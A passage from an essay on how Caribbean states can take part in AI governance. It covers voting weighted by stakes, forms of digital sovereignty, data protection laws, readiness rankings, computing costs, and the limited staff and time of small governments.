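If everyone votes in their own interest, the combined weight of x's supporters minus that of y's supporters equals the total of *f* under x minus the total under y. Option x therefore wins exactly when it does more good, as measured by *f*.

Suppose an AI provider wants the right to end a service at short notice, which would lower its prices. Ninety people in a large country would each gain 1 unit of well-being. Ten people on an island, whose clinic relies on the service, would each lose 20. With equal votes, the proposal passes by 90 to 10. If each vote is weighted by the units that person would gain or lose, it fails by 200 to 90. Votes can also be weighted by the change in the square root of each person's well-being. A fall from 9 units to 4 then counts as 1, while a fall from 100 to 95 counts as about 0.25, so a worse-off person's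 loss has roughly four times the weight of a better-off person's equal loss.

The Caribbean AI Task Force complains that Caribbean people use AI intensively without "proportional influence" over it. But stakes belong to individuals, so influence proportional to them might give the region less weight than it already has in the UN General Assembly. CARICOM's share of the votes there is at least thirty times its share of the world's people. To justify that, the average person in CARICOM would need at least thirty times as much at stake as the average person elsewhere. Latin America and the Caribbean account for 14 percent of global visits to AI services, according to ECLAC figures in the Task Force's report, and for about 8 percent of the world's population. That suggests the region's stakes per person are somewhat above average, but far less than thirty times the average.

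The principle that power should be proportional to stakes gives the Caribbean no special weight in decisions about engineered pandemics, because one would threaten people everywhere. It does give Jamaicans most of the say over how strictly a filter should treat Patois in Jamaica, because nearly all the people with something at stake are Jamaicans. The principle therefore supports local control over local questions much better than it supports an equal seat in every AI forum.

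The proposal also needs someone to measure the stakes, and a company or government that did so would be judging its own case. Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that they offer no ready-made method for measuring them. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss an alternative from Goodin and Ana Tanasoca that avoids the problem. Everyone would receive the same total voting power and could distribute it freely among decisions. Applied to states, this would suit a ministry with three officials, which could use all its voting power on decisions about hurricane warnings.

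Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept the freedom to leave as a substitute for a say only in large anonymous groups, and only when the decision doesn't have to reflect people's interests in a complex way, as when customers choose a cheaper phone plan. A company's treatment of Patois does not meet these conditions, even if dissatisfied users can leave, because a provider that loses a few thousand Jamaican users will not learn which rule drove them away.

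So the second premise is plausible if it means that people whom a decision seriously affects should get a hearing, and much weaker if it means that every affected state should have an equal vote. The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that rule-makers who never asked how their decisions would affect the Caribbean have wronged people there, though not necessarily by keeping the final decision for themselves.

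### Better knowledge and better compliance

One argument for inclusion, which doesn't depend on anyone having a right to it, is that people in the region know things that rule-makers elsewhere do not, such as which words a frightened caller uses or which software runs the only hospital on an island. Rules that take account of this knowledge will probably work better. But rule-makers can get it by hiring Caribbean experts or holding a consultation, so this is a stronger argument for asking people than for giving their governments power.

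People may also follow rules more willingly if they helped to make them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey cite evidence that companies are more productive when workers have more autonomy and a say in decisions. States may behave differently. Caribbean governments helped to negotiate the data protection promise in their trade agreement with the EU, yet Barbados and Jamaica passed their data protection acts more than a decade after the negotiations ended. A shortage of lawyers, money and parliamentary time can delay even a rule that everyone supports.

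Whether small states comply could still matter a great deal to large ones. The Bahamas registers one of the world's largest merchant fleets, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had its headquarters there when it collapsed in 2022. An AI company that wanted to avoid strict rules might register somewhere similar. Most Caribbean islands could not spare the electricity to train a frontier model, but a company can register in one country and rent its computers in another. Governments that want to prevent this will need the cooperation of states they have so far left out of writing the rules.

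### Why not leave it to the powerful?

Small states get many good rules for free. Jamaica did not pay to draft the GDPR or to test frontier models, and its people benefit if either makes products safer. A government with few diplomats may be rational to leave this work to others and stay away from some meetings. That does not justify excluding it, because a government can choose to stay away only if it was invited. Rules written elsewhere can also fit badly, and a small state that copies them may end up with a law it cannot enforce, which is the Task Force's worry about "copy-paste governance".

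A harder objection is that only governments with frontier developers on their territory can restrain those developers. Washington's June export order supports this, since it led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, which no UN vote could have done. An agreement between the United States and China might do more to prevent a catastrophe than a treaty signed by 190 other countries.

The United States and China began to talk about AI. In July 2026, the Brookings Institution was still preparing participants for a dialogue with its guide, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). In September, after a summit, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November.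 Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks included this.

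These talks show who has the power to act, but they have produced no published rule that a third country could read or check. Their success also depends on relations between Washington and Beijing. And the ability to restrain a company doesn't make a government a good representative of everyone the company affects. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would let trustees act for people who cannot represent themselves, such as future generations, but they hold that people should represent themselves whenever possible. People in the Caribbean can do so through their governments. Washington and Beijing should not wait for the rest of the world before they agree on limits for dangerous systems, but they could still publish what they agree, share warnings of incidents and hear from other states before they make the limits permanent.

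Negotiations that include many countries are also slow. Governments negotiated the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea from 1973 to 1982, and it took effect only in 1994. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months. A negotiation as long as the Law of the Sea's would finish too late to address that threat. But the Law of the Sea negotiation did give small states a lasting role, and the authority that regulates mining of the international seabed is based in Kingston, Jamaica.

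Some forms of participation take only weeks. Anthropic announced its second group of partners about eight weeks after its first, and in that time it could have asked CARICOM's security agency, IMPACS, which software the region's hospitals and power companies depend on. In an emergency, a company or government can act first and consult afterwards, provided it then has to review the decision. Standing rules, such as those on who receives restricted models, allow much more time for consultation.

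Finally, a government with a seat may not represent its people. Haiti had no nationally elected officials left after its last senators' terms ended in January 2023. A government might also want a model like Mythos to spy on its critics, which is a good reason not to give such tools to every state that asks. But the same doubt applies to powerful states. China's leaders do not face competitive elections, yet few people suggest excluding China from talks on AI. When a government represents its people poorly, rule-makers can also hear from institutions such as Haiti's hospitals, universities and trade unions, whose members speak the language that the filters handle badly.

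## What regional sovereignty over AI could mean

In June 2026, a US government order cut Caribbean customers off from two of Anthropic's models. Caribbean politicians increasingly respond to this kind of dependence by calling for sovereignty, but they use the word to mean several things. Philip Davis, the prime minister of The Bahamas, uses "digital sovereignty" to mean a people's right to control how its data is used, including who may earn money from it and whose laws apply, according to The Tribune's *PM Davis* (2026). Others call this data sovereignty. "Sovereign AI" usually means models or computers that a state or region controls itself, which is more expensive.

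| Kind of sovereignty | Main costs | What it could prevent | What it would not prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power over AI used at home | Lawyers, a regulator, and products that companies withhold | A bank rejecting loans by software with no appeal | A foreign supplier ending a service |
| Control of data | A regulator, secure storage, and tougher and dearer contracts | A contractor selling patients' records | Training on material that is already public |
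| Ownership of computing and models | Chips, electricity, cooling, engineers, and new machines every few years | Loss of a service on a foreign government's orders | Dependence on whoever makes the chips |
| A community's control of its cultural material | Years of recording, and the money to enforce a licence | The sale of an archive without the speakers' consent | Copying from the open internet |

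A government can have one of these forms of sovereignty without the others. Saint Lucia could ban an AI product without owning any servers. It could also own a data centre and use it to run a foreign model that handles Kwéyòl poorly.

### Laws that exist mostly on paper

Legal power costs the least because it needs no hardware, and independent Caribbean states already have it, though many have hardly used it. The Caribbean AI Task Force counts eleven CARICOM members that have passed data protection laws, but it describes only those of The Bahamas, Barbados and Jamaica as in force with a commissioner in place. Trinidad and Tobago passed its act in 2011, but has brought only parts of it into force and has no working regulator. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines passed a Privacy Act in 2003 and never brought it into force, and no foreign company or summit caused these delays.

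Davis argues that law can also give a country power over equipment it doesn't own. He told a UN telecommunications forum in Nassau on 2 September that small island states could control undersea cables through landing rights, open-access duties and licence conditions (reported in The Tribune's *Small islands paying “sovereignty discount” in digital economy, says PM* (2026)). A cable company needs a government's permission to come ashore, so the government can make a repair deadline a condition of that permission. Such conditions matter to islands because cables carry more than 99 percent of international data and suffer 150 to 200 faults a year, by Davis's figures. A volcanic eruption cut Tonga's cable in January 2022.

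Later that month in New York, he went further and called on Africa and the Caribbean to build and own more of the infrastructure that carries their people, money and data, according to The Tribune's *PM* (2026). The two positions are compatible, but a new cable costs tens of millions of dollars, while adding a licence condition takes some officials' time.

Data often leaves the region even when the sender and receiver are neighbours. The Task Force repeats an estimate that 75 to 85 percent of Latin American and Caribbean internet traffic passed through Miami. That figure comes from a 2013 study for the International Telecommunication Union and covers all of Latin America, so it is a poor guide to an island's traffic today. Several islands have since opened internet exchange points, where local networks hand traffic directly to each other. An exchange point needs little more than a switch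 in a secure room. With one in place, a message sent across Castries stays on the island, and local services keep running when a cable breaks.

A local internet exchange point makes no difference to a question typed into ChatGPT, because the model runs abroad. Routing traffic through Miami brings it within reach of American surveillance law. Encryption hides the contents of most messages, but usually not which networks are communicating or when.

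### The Brave Architecture at the Commonwealth summit

The Commonwealth is an association of 56 states, most of them former British colonies. Its leaders met in Antigua and Barbuda from 1 to 4 November 2026. On 3 November, Davis presented a plan to the business forum held alongside the summit. He called it the "Brave Architecture", which happens to be his nickname, and it has four pillars:

- **Skills that travel.** Members would recognise each other's qualifications, so a certificate from Freeport would count in London, Toronto and India.
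- **Data that answers to national laws.** Members would agree common rules on how companies collect, protect and use citizens' data, and on how governments tax it.
- **Shared infrastructure.** Members would pool money for data centres and cyber defences.
- **Stories we own.** A Commonwealth fund would digitise and protect music, archives and languages. Communities would have a say in how AI developers train on this material and a share of the benefits.

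The last three pillars correspond fairly closely to the kinds of sovereignty in the table. The pillar on skills is about jobs and could work against the others, because an engineer whose Bahamian diploma is recognized in Toronto can leave Nassau more easily. Ramlal already worries that such people emigrate.

Davis wants the plan mainly for bargaining power. Small countries offer technology companies tax breaks and access to their people's data, he said, and "end up bidding against our own neighbours" (The Tribune's *PM urges unity to confront top technology companies* (2026)). He is right about the incentive, and The Bahamas itself has used low taxes to attract foreign business for decades. His claim that 56 nations with 2.7 billion people could together set the terms is less convincing, because more than half of those people live in India, which has its own technology industry to promote.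 Britain and Canada also have AI companies, and both were party to all seven initiatives in the UN Advisory Body's count. These three governments might accept model clauses for data contracts, but they have little reason to join a common front over data taxes.

Davis asked the leaders to commission a detailed plan by their next meeting. They normally meet every two years (Coto, 2026, *Dozens of Commonwealth leaders descend on Antigua during global political turbulence*), so that would mean 2028. The leaders adopted their communiqué the next day at a private retreat (Commonwealth, 2026, *CHOGM 2026*). The communiqué's main commitments concern climate finance, maritime boundaries, trade and investment, according to PINA's *Commonwealth leaders commit to climate finance, trade and Pacific resilience* (2026).

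The Commonwealth secretariat's announcement of the communiqué (Commonwealth, 2026) mentions neither AI nor the Bahamian plan. The communiqué is much longer and may still cover either, but it would be surprising for the announcement to omit an order for a plan covering 56 countries. The timing can't have helped, since foreign ministers had finished shaping the leaders' agenda on 2 November, the day before Davis spoke.

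The summit did more about skills than about data. The Commonwealth planned a fund to teach digital skills to about 10 million young adults, and its secretary-general told Coto that she hoped companies and foundations would contribute. The Commonwealth also announced half a billion US dollars in commitments, partly for young people's skills.

Earlier Commonwealth work on AI was just as general. In the Commonwealth's *CHOGAM 2024 Leaders Statements&Communique* (2024), leaders committed to "ethical and inclusive growth" in AI. The secretariat also runs an AI consortium with companies and universities to help small states with policy and training. This help can make a ministry better at buying AI, but it doesn't change where the data and computers are located.

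In 2026, Pacific leaders endorsed their first joint principles on AI, the journalist Pita Ligaiula reported from Palau. The principles are to guide a governance framework that the leaders will consider in 2027. The leaders also called for digital sovereignty and for protection of Pacific languages and traditional knowledge.

### Is data the new sugar?

Davis compares data to the raw materials that the Caribbean once shipped abroad for others to process. Abiola Inniss, a Caribbean specialist in intellectual property, goes much further in *Safeguarding Caribbean Culture and Sovereignty in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warning that the region is becoming a "digital plantation". She argues that AI companies copy its music, folklore, news and Creole speech without permission or payment and sell products made from them. She calls the underlying attitude *data nullius*, after *terra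 nullius*, the doctrine by which colonisers treated inhabited land as belonging to nobody.

Inniss wants CARICOM to require consent and a licence before anyone trains AI on Caribbean cultural material. A regional registry would record the material, an audit would establish what companies have already copied, and CARICOM would negotiate licences collectively. She addressed her brief to CARICOM's heads of government but published it on her own blog, credited to an institute that bears her name, so it has not been through outside review.

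Her evidence of how much AI companies take from the Caribbean is weak. Under a heading about what these companies extract, she lists US$1.4 trillion in global exports of creative services, but that total includes software and research and doesn't measure what anyone took from the region. She describes the region's own share only as "negligible".

Inniss also overstates American law when she writes that "fair use", the doctrine that allows some copying without permission, lets companies train on anything without paying. American judges have disagreed about this. In 2025 one of them held that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but not keep a library of pirated ones, and the company agreed to pay US$1.5 billion to settle the case. Yet the settlement supports her broader complaint, because it covered only books with a timely US copyright registration. A novelist in Kingston who had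 not registered her book in the US would have received nothing, even if Anthropic had copied it.

The comparison with sugar is imperfect because the singer still has the song after it is copied. The singer loses income and control, though the income may be small. If a developer paid US$1 billion for all its training material and one ten-thousandth of it was Caribbean, the whole region would get US$100,000. Foreign labels also hold the rights to many of the best-known reggae recordings, so part of any licence fee would go to London or New York. Control is a better reason for a licence than income, particularly for material that a developer can't replace, such as hours of transcribed Patois.

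### Te Hiku Media's licence

Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster in New Zealand's far north, has tried this kind of control. Its archive was a useful start for building a speech recogniser, but it also needed audio matched with exact text. In 2018 Te Hiku asked the public to read Māori phrases aloud on a website, and about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours within ten days.

Lionbridge, an American company, was offering about $45 an hour for Māori speech, which would have come to about $13,500 for Te Hiku's 300 hours. Te Hiku declined to sell and wrote its own licence, named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Under this licence, it looks after the recordings for the people who gave them and doesn't claim to own them. Anyone who wants to use them needs permission, and the benefits must go back to Māori. Te Hiku decided against releasing the data freely because open data is most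 useful to those with the most computers.

Te Hiku reports that its speech recogniser transcribes Māori with 92 percent accuracy. The organisation gained control of its language data, but it still relied on chips and free software from the American company Nvidia. In 2019 New Zealand's government granted about NZ$13 million over seven years for this work and related tools.

The licence can cover only recordings that Te Hiku holds. In 2022, OpenAI listed 1,381 hours of audio labelled as Māori in the training data for Whisper, its speech recogniser. Te Hiku could refuse to supply a company with recordings, but it couldn't stop that company from training on audio that was already online.

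A Caribbean archive could copy the licence fairly easily. The University of the West Indies already holds the BBC Caribbean Service's recordings and can set conditions for their use. Deciding who speaks for the community would be harder. Māori tribes have recognised institutions, and Māori has been an official language since 1987. Patois has no official status, and its speakers have no equivalent institutions. Many of them live in London, Toronto and New York. If the culture ministry became the guardian, the state would have control instead of the community, and dancehall artists who criticise the government might have reason to object.

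### Chips, electricity and hurricanes

Ramlal fears that owning the computers that run AI could leave the Caribbean more exposed, even though it looks like the most complete form of independence. Large AI systems need advanced chips, which are scarce and subject to export controls, so a government that spent heavily to avoid foreign software could end up depending on foreign hardware. These systems also need a lot of electricity and cooling water, which hospitals and farms need too, in a region with hurricanes, earthquakes and occasional volcanic eruptions.

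US export controls are less of an obstacle than Ramlal suggests, at least for modest plans. Ramlal cites a US rule from January 2025 that would have capped the number of advanced chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. Even under that rule, a buyer in most countries could have imported about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips a year outside the cap, worth roughly US$50 million. Rules from 2023 still required a licence for sales to countries under a US arms embargo, which included Haiti but not Jamaica or Barbados. The US has rewritten its chip rules almost every year since 2022, though, so a government planning a data centre for 2028 can't know what it will be allowed to buy.

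Electricity is the harder limit on developing frontier models. American companies now build AI sites that each draw a gigawatt, more than Jamaica's entire grid supplies at its peak. Running a finished model takes far less electricity. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable machines can download and run the models.

As a rough example of the cost, suppose a ministry buys a server with eight high-end chips for US$350,000 and keeps it for five years. The server and its cooling draw 14 kilowatts around the clock, and electricity costs 30 US cents per kilowatt-hour, a plausible price on many islands.

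- The server costs 350,000 ÷ 5 = US$70,000 a year.
- The electricity costs 14 × 8,760 hours × 0.30 = about US$37,000 a year.
- Together they cost about US$107,000 a year, before anyone pays an engineer.

If renting a similar server abroad costs US$20 an hour, US$107,000 buys about 5,300 hours, or 61 percent of a year. Owning is cheaper only if the server is in use more than about 60 percent of the time. A single ministry in Grenada, whose staff mostly work eight hours a day on weekdays, would use it far less than that. Ten governments sharing the server might use it enough if they also ran jobs such as transcribing archives overnight.

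This is the best argument for the Task Force's answer to Ramlal. The Task Force rejects competition at the frontier as neither feasible nor necessary. It recommends that states explore shared computing spread over several storm-resistant sites, and that they prefer open-source software to avoid being locked in to one supplier. It deliberately leaves cost estimates to the institutions that would pay. Ramlal's preference for models that need little computing power fits this plan. For instance, the medium-sized Whisper model that Jamaican researchers trained on Patois songs can run on a single graphics card.

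Spreading the sites out makes sense in a hurricane zone. Guyana and Trinidad lie south of the usual storm tracks, so a server there would probably have kept running when Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica. The Task Force also lists "sovereign cloud initiatives" in Guyana, meaning storage and computing that the state controls. But Guyana's Data Protection Act of 2023 is not fully in force, so a Jamaican hospital that moved its records there would give up the protection of a working regulator at home. Shared infrastructure therefore needs common data rules first, and the Task Force makes them a prerequisite for regional data sharing.

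Open models also bring some dependence. Nobody abroad can switch off a model that runs in Port of Spain, but its operators would have to repair it themselves. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, so a government might only replace one foreign supplier with another. It would also have to decide how strict the filters should be in each Creole and find people to test them.

### Hosting someone else's data centre

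In an August 2026 speech to the Caribbean telecommunications industry, Jerome Fitzgerald, the Bahamian minister of economic affairs, was sceptical that hosting a foreign company's data centre moves a country towards digital sovereignty. "Hosting is not ownership," he said, and asked whether countries should provide land, power, water, roads and tax concessions and then pay rent to use the services (The Tribune's *Fitzgerald urges Caribbean to seize digital sovereignty* (2026)). A prime minister offered such a data centre would probably still call it a step towards digital sovereignty.

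The island would gain some legal power. Its inspectors could enter the building, its courts could seize equipment, and its government could tax the company or attach conditions to its permit. Much of this power depends on the investment contract, which may freeze taxes and rules for decades. Once the building is up, the company can't easily move it, which gives the government some leverage. But the company has leverage too if the island has rebuilt its power supply around that one customer.

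The island's control of data would hardly change. The machines might process emails from Ohio and hold nothing about the island's residents. If they did hold the island's health records, American authorities could require an American operator to hand them over, because a 2018 US law covers data that American companies control anywhere in the world. Fitzgerald's question about who holds the encryption keys matters more than where the machines are. If the health ministry alone has the keys, the operator can hand over only encrypted files.

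Estonia keeps copies of essential government records in Luxembourg, more than a thousand kilometres away, under a treaty that gives the site protections similar to an embassy's. Luxembourg hosts the machines but can't inspect them, so Estonia controls the data even though it is stored abroad. For an island that could lose its only data centre overnight, a protected copy abroad may be more useful than a rule that all data must stay in the country.

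The island would have no computing power of its own unless it negotiated a share of the machines' time for its university or weather service. The American order of June 2026 would also have applied to Anthropic's models on a server in Nassau, because it restricted who could use them regardless of where they ran. Communities would not gain control over their songs and stories either.

So hosting brings some legal power, but it brings the other kinds only if the contract provides for them. Fitzgerald proposes that public technology contracts require open standards, independent audits, Caribbean-controlled encryption and knowledge transfer to local staff. He also wants common regional standards for data centres, so that investors can't play one island off against another.

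### When the government holds the keys

The phrase "Caribbean-controlled encryption" doesn't specify who in the Caribbean would control it. Davis defines digital sovereignty as a right of the people, but most of his proposals give powers to governments, and those powers can conflict with that right. For example, a health ministry with its own encryption keys can keep a foreign company out of patients' records, but patients may be worse off than before if the police can get the same keys without a warrant.

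Caribbean governments have abused or overreached with such powers. In November 2010, Trinidad and Tobago's prime minister, Kamla Persad-Bissessar, told parliament that a state intelligence agency had illegally tapped the phones of the president, judges, politicians and journalists. In 2019, Jamaica's Supreme Court struck down a law that would have made everyone enrol in a national identity system and supply biometric data. The court found the law violated the constitutional right to privacy.

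Storing data abroad sometimes protects people from their own government. Police in Port of Spain who want a journalist's messages from a server in Virginia generally have to go through American legal channels, which takes time and creates a record. Moving the server to Trinidad could remove that obstacle, and Trinidad and Tobago's data protection act still has no working regulator. The messages are not safe in Virginia either, because American surveillance law protects foreigners abroad much less than it protects Americans.

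Caribbean governments can reduce this danger by setting up an independent regulator and requiring warrants before they build a national cloud, so that citizens have somewhere to complain when officials misuse it. Guyana and Trinidad and Tobago have not yet finished this work. A regional cloud could add a technical safeguard by splitting the encryption key so that no single holder can use it. If a ministry in Georgetown held one part and the Caribbean Court of Justice in Port of Spain held the other, neither could open a patient's file alone.

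## What a small state needs in order to use a seat

A government with a seat at a meeting also needs the capacity to influence the result, which means staff, expertise, evidence, a settled national position, money and time. A small government has few lawyers and engineers who understand AI, and it needs the same people to staff an independent data regulator and to negotiate AI rules abroad.

Suppose a delegate at the UN wants to add a clause on testing AI in languages with few speakers. She must have read the draft, know enough to propose workable wording, bring data from her own country to support it, and have her government's authority to accept a compromise. Without these she can still attend and vote, but she will probably not change the text.

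### The same few people

Andrea Jacobs, a lawyer, is Antigua and Barbuda's AI focal point and represents the country in international forums. Craig Ramlal, the engineer who served on the UN Advisory Body, runs the AI centre and the control systems group at the University of the West Indies. He also chairs the Caribbean AI Task Force and sits on a CARICOM security committee and a regional AI working group. He advises the region's examinations council, a joint UN and CARICOM programme on AI, and a UN project on AI plans for small islands.

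Several regional bodies would lose an AI adviser at once if Ramlal fell ill. The Task Force's report agrees with much of Ramlal's Brookings essay, but that agreement deserves less weight than it would from two independent sources, because he chaired the Task Force.

The region has plenty of young people with basic computing skills. *Artificial intelligence readiness in the Caribbean* (Alexander, Døhl Diouf and Wooding, 2024) reports that about 17,300 candidates passed the 2022 Caribbean school-leaving exam in information technology at the level universities require. But few go on to advanced research. ECLAC's *Strengthening the artificial intelligence readiness of the Caribbean* (2025) reports only 19 doctoral students enrolled in information technology at six Caribbean universities. A negotiator doesn't need a doctorate, but a country that wants to check a company's claims about its AI model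 needs a few people with that training.

Some people who do train then emigrate. The best-known figures come from a 2006 International Monetary Fund paper, which found that many Caribbean countries had lost more than 70 percent of their workers with over twelve years of schooling. Those figures cover people who had left by about 2000, long before employers were hiring for generative AI. Such estimates also often include people who left as children and studied abroad. The Caribbean AI Task Force sensibly treats the 2006 figures as evidence of a lasting problem rather than a measure of current migration.

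The Fragile States Index, a newer indicator, is more encouraging. It scores countries from 0 to 10 on the loss of skilled people, and Alexander and colleagues found that every Caribbean country it covered except Jamaica and Cuba had improved since 2017. Jamaica has scored above 9 every year since 2021. These scores are ratings, though, and nobody has a current count of the AI specialists who have left.

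Pay is an obvious reason for specialists to emigrate. In one survey of software developers, most Caribbean AI professionals earned less than US$20,000 a year, while respondents in Bermuda, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands reported US$140,000 or more. Several countries had only one respondent, so these figures are close to anecdotal. They do suggest that a ministry in Kingston may lose staff to a neighbouring island as well as to Toronto. Some specialists also stay at home and work remotely for foreign companies, and emigration figures would not include them.

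### What the readiness scores measure

Officials often judge a country's capacity by the Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. In the 2023 edition, sixteen Caribbean countries (CARICOM's fourteen UN members plus Cuba and the Dominican Republic) averaged about 51 out of 100 on data and infrastructure, 33 on government and 28 on the technology sector. Without Cuba and the Dominican Republic, the government average falls to 30.

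All but the Dominican Republic scored zero on "Vision", which measured only whether a government had a national AI strategy, not whether it carried the strategy out. Vision made up a quarter of the government score, which made up a third of the total, so having a strategy was worth 8.3 points out of 100. Barbados ranked 102nd with 40.1 points, and a strategy would have lifted it to 48.5 points and 73rd place.

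The Task Force lists Jamaica as 93rd in the 2025 edition, with no other CARICOM state in the top 100. It used a version published in December 2025, which Oxford Insights replaced a month later because it contained wrong scores and ranks. The corrected version (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) places Jamaica 99th of 195, still the only CARICOM state in the top 100. The Task Force's table also puts the superseded 2025 ranks beside 2024 scores, so Jamaica appears to lead the region despite scoring lower than seven of its neighbours.

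Editions of the Oxford Insights index are hard to compare. Oxford Insights used to assess how ready a government was to use AI in public services. For 2025 it assessed how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, and it rebuilt the index around 69 indicators. Saint Kitts and Nevis fell from 106th in 2023 to 170th in 2025, but its government can't have become that much weaker in two years. More than 40 percent of its 2023 data consisted of estimates, mostly averages for countries in the same region and income group, which includes Chile and Uruguay.

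Some of the newer scores are odd too. Iida and colleagues give Barbados 6 out of 100 for adopting AI in the public sector and give Haiti 15, although Haiti's government has lost control of much of its capital. They give Antigua and Barbuda 13, but the country's own assessment, conducted with UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, found its digital government services strong, according to Real News Antigua. The two exercises measure somewhat different things, but a minister who read both would not know whether the government was doing badly.

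Alexander and colleagues note that several indicators suit small countries badly and that the 2023 index left out the skills of public servants. The index counted technology start-ups worth over a billion dollars and supercomputers among the world's top 500, neither of which would help a delegate in Geneva. In the corrected 2025 edition, San Marino ranks 112th, below Jamaica, and has about half Jamaica's score for policy capacity. Yet San Marino could take part in drafting the Council of Europe's AI convention. A readiness score is therefore weak evidence of a country's influence abroad.

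### Strategies and data protection laws

| CARICOM member | Rank in corrected 2025 index | National AI strategy | Data protection law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica | 99 | Policy in draft | In force since 2023, with a regulator |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 120 | In development | Passed 2011, partly in force |
| The Bahamas | 123 | In development | Passed 2003, in force, with a commissioner |
| Saint Lucia | 142 | None reported | Passed 2011 |
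| Guyana | 146 | None | Passed 2023, not fully in force |
| Antigua and Barbuda | 147 | None | Passed 2013, partly in force |
| Barbados | 155 | None reported | In force since 2021, with a commissioner |
| Belize | 158 | None reported | Passed 2021, not fully in force |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 166 | None reported | Passed 2003, never in force |
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | 170 | None reported | Passed 2018 |
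| Dominica | 174 | None reported | None |
| Grenada | 176 | None reported | Passed 2023, no working regulator |
| Suriname | 181 | None reported | Draft from 2020 |
| Haiti | 190 | None reported | None |
| Montserrat | Not listed | None reported | None of its own; UK arrangements cover part |

The entries on strategies and laws come mainly from the Task Force, which describes strategies as of early 2026 and draws on legal surveys from 2024 and 2025. A government whose law has taken effect since then may deserve a better entry.

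Jamaica's entry is in dispute. Iida and colleagues credit the country with publishing a strategy in 2025, the third in the Caribbean after the Dominican Republic's and Cuba's. The Task Force found published policy direction but could not confirm that the government had adopted a strategy. Dennis Zulu, the UN's coordinator in Jamaica, supports the Task Force's reading. In the Joint SDG Fund's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (May 2026), he wrote that the government had decided to draft a national AI policy and that the country had no dedicated body to oversee AI. Jamaica may therefore owe part of its rise from 122nd to 99th to a strategy that the cabinet has not adopted.

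A delegate needs a negotiating position, and a strategy doesn't provide one. A strategy might promise to train teachers, but the delegate needs to know whether her government would support requiring companies to test AI in local languages if that delayed new products at home. The ministries of education, trade and justice might each answer differently, so somebody has to get them to agree before she leaves for the talks.

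Data protection laws help in a more practical way, because a working regulator employs people who handle complaints about software and can explain what went wrong. The Bahamas, Barbados and Jamaica can send such a person to a negotiation, but Dominica and Haiti can't.

Even larger countries often don't budget for their AI strategies. ECLAC and a Chilean research centre studied twenty countries in Latin America and the Caribbean and found that 85 percent had a strategy in force or in development, but only Brazil and Colombia had budgeted for AI within their national frameworks, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Latin America and the Caribbean urged to take ownership of artificial intelligence* (2026).

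### Countries missing from the data

A delegate also needs evidence, and the region produces little of it. Jamaica spends 0.06 percent of its GDP on research and development, and its researchers published 13 AI-related papers between 2019 and 2024.

International datasets fill few of the gaps. Oxford Insights left Dominica out of its 2024 index for lack of data and has not listed Montserrat in the last two editions. The Task Force found no recent published figure for internet use in Dominica, and Haiti's latest was from 2021. Alexander and colleagues found that in 2024 the OECD's online collection of AI policies held more than 1,000 entries but none from a Caribbean country. The collection was missing the Dominican Republic's strategy, which already existed.

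The Task Force's view is that being left out of a ranking may harm a country more than placing low in it. This is plausible, since an official in Washington who sorts a spreadsheet to choose countries for a programme won't see one that isn't listed. But nobody has traced a lost investment or grant to missing Caribbean data, and a very low rank might deter an investor just as much.

An estimate that looks like a measurement may mislead readers more than a blank entry. Readers could at least see from Dominica's blank entry in 2024 that information was missing. The 2023 index put Saint Kitts and Nevis ahead of Guyana and Saint Lucia, and a donor who missed the note on estimated data could have concluded that Saint Kitts and Nevis needed less help than the other two.

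A lack of reliable data weakens a small state in negotiations. If Jamaica asked for an AI agreement to cover job losses, other delegates would want to know how many jobs were at risk, but its government and its outsourcing industry disagree on how many jobs the industry has. A regular survey of employers would fix this and cost far less than a data centre.

### One official's year

Suppose a ministry in Antigua and Barbuda has one official for AI and sends her to the main 2026 meetings open to her. The table assumes two days of preparation and follow-up for each day of meetings, US$400 for each day abroad, and return fares of US$600 to US$2,500. It also assumes that the regional meeting lasts two days and takes place in Trinidad.

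| Meeting | Meeting days | Travel days | Preparation and follow-up | Travel cost (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February | 5 | 3 | 10 | 5,700 |
| UN Global Dialogue and AI for Good summit, Geneva, July | 5 | 2 | 10 | 4,600 |
| UN General Assembly's high-level week, New York, September | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3,500 |
| Commonwealth summit, Antigua, November | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| One regional AI meeting | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2,200 |
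| Two meetings of the ISO and IEC joint AI committee | 10 | 4 | 20 | 9,600 |
| **Total** | **31** | **13** | **62** | **25,600** |

That comes to 106 days, or 48 percent of a 220-day working year. The G7 summit in France and the G20 summit in the United States would add no days, because Antigua and Barbuda belongs to neither group.

The travel costs about US$26,000, roughly a quarter of the yearly cost of the shared AI server in the earlier example. Almost any government could afford that, and international funds sometimes pay such fares. The official's time is much harder to replace. While she is in New Delhi, nobody is finishing the data protection law or working on AI lessons for schools, which the national assessment recommended. She also can't attend every meeting, since the AI for Good summit opened in Geneva on the second day of the Global Dialogue.

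The total depends most on the assumed preparation time. If she prepared for half a day for each meeting day, the total would fall to about 60 days, but she would arrive having barely read the drafts. Joining online would save the travel days but no reading time. Sharing the work with neighbouring states would save more time.

The minister could also free 34 days by skipping the standards committee. But delegates there write detailed technical text, and standards-setting is an area where countries may lack the capacity to act alone, according to the study by ECLAC and its Chilean partner. If she cares about wording, she might do better to keep the committee and miss some of the speeches.

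### Too few means, or too little interest?

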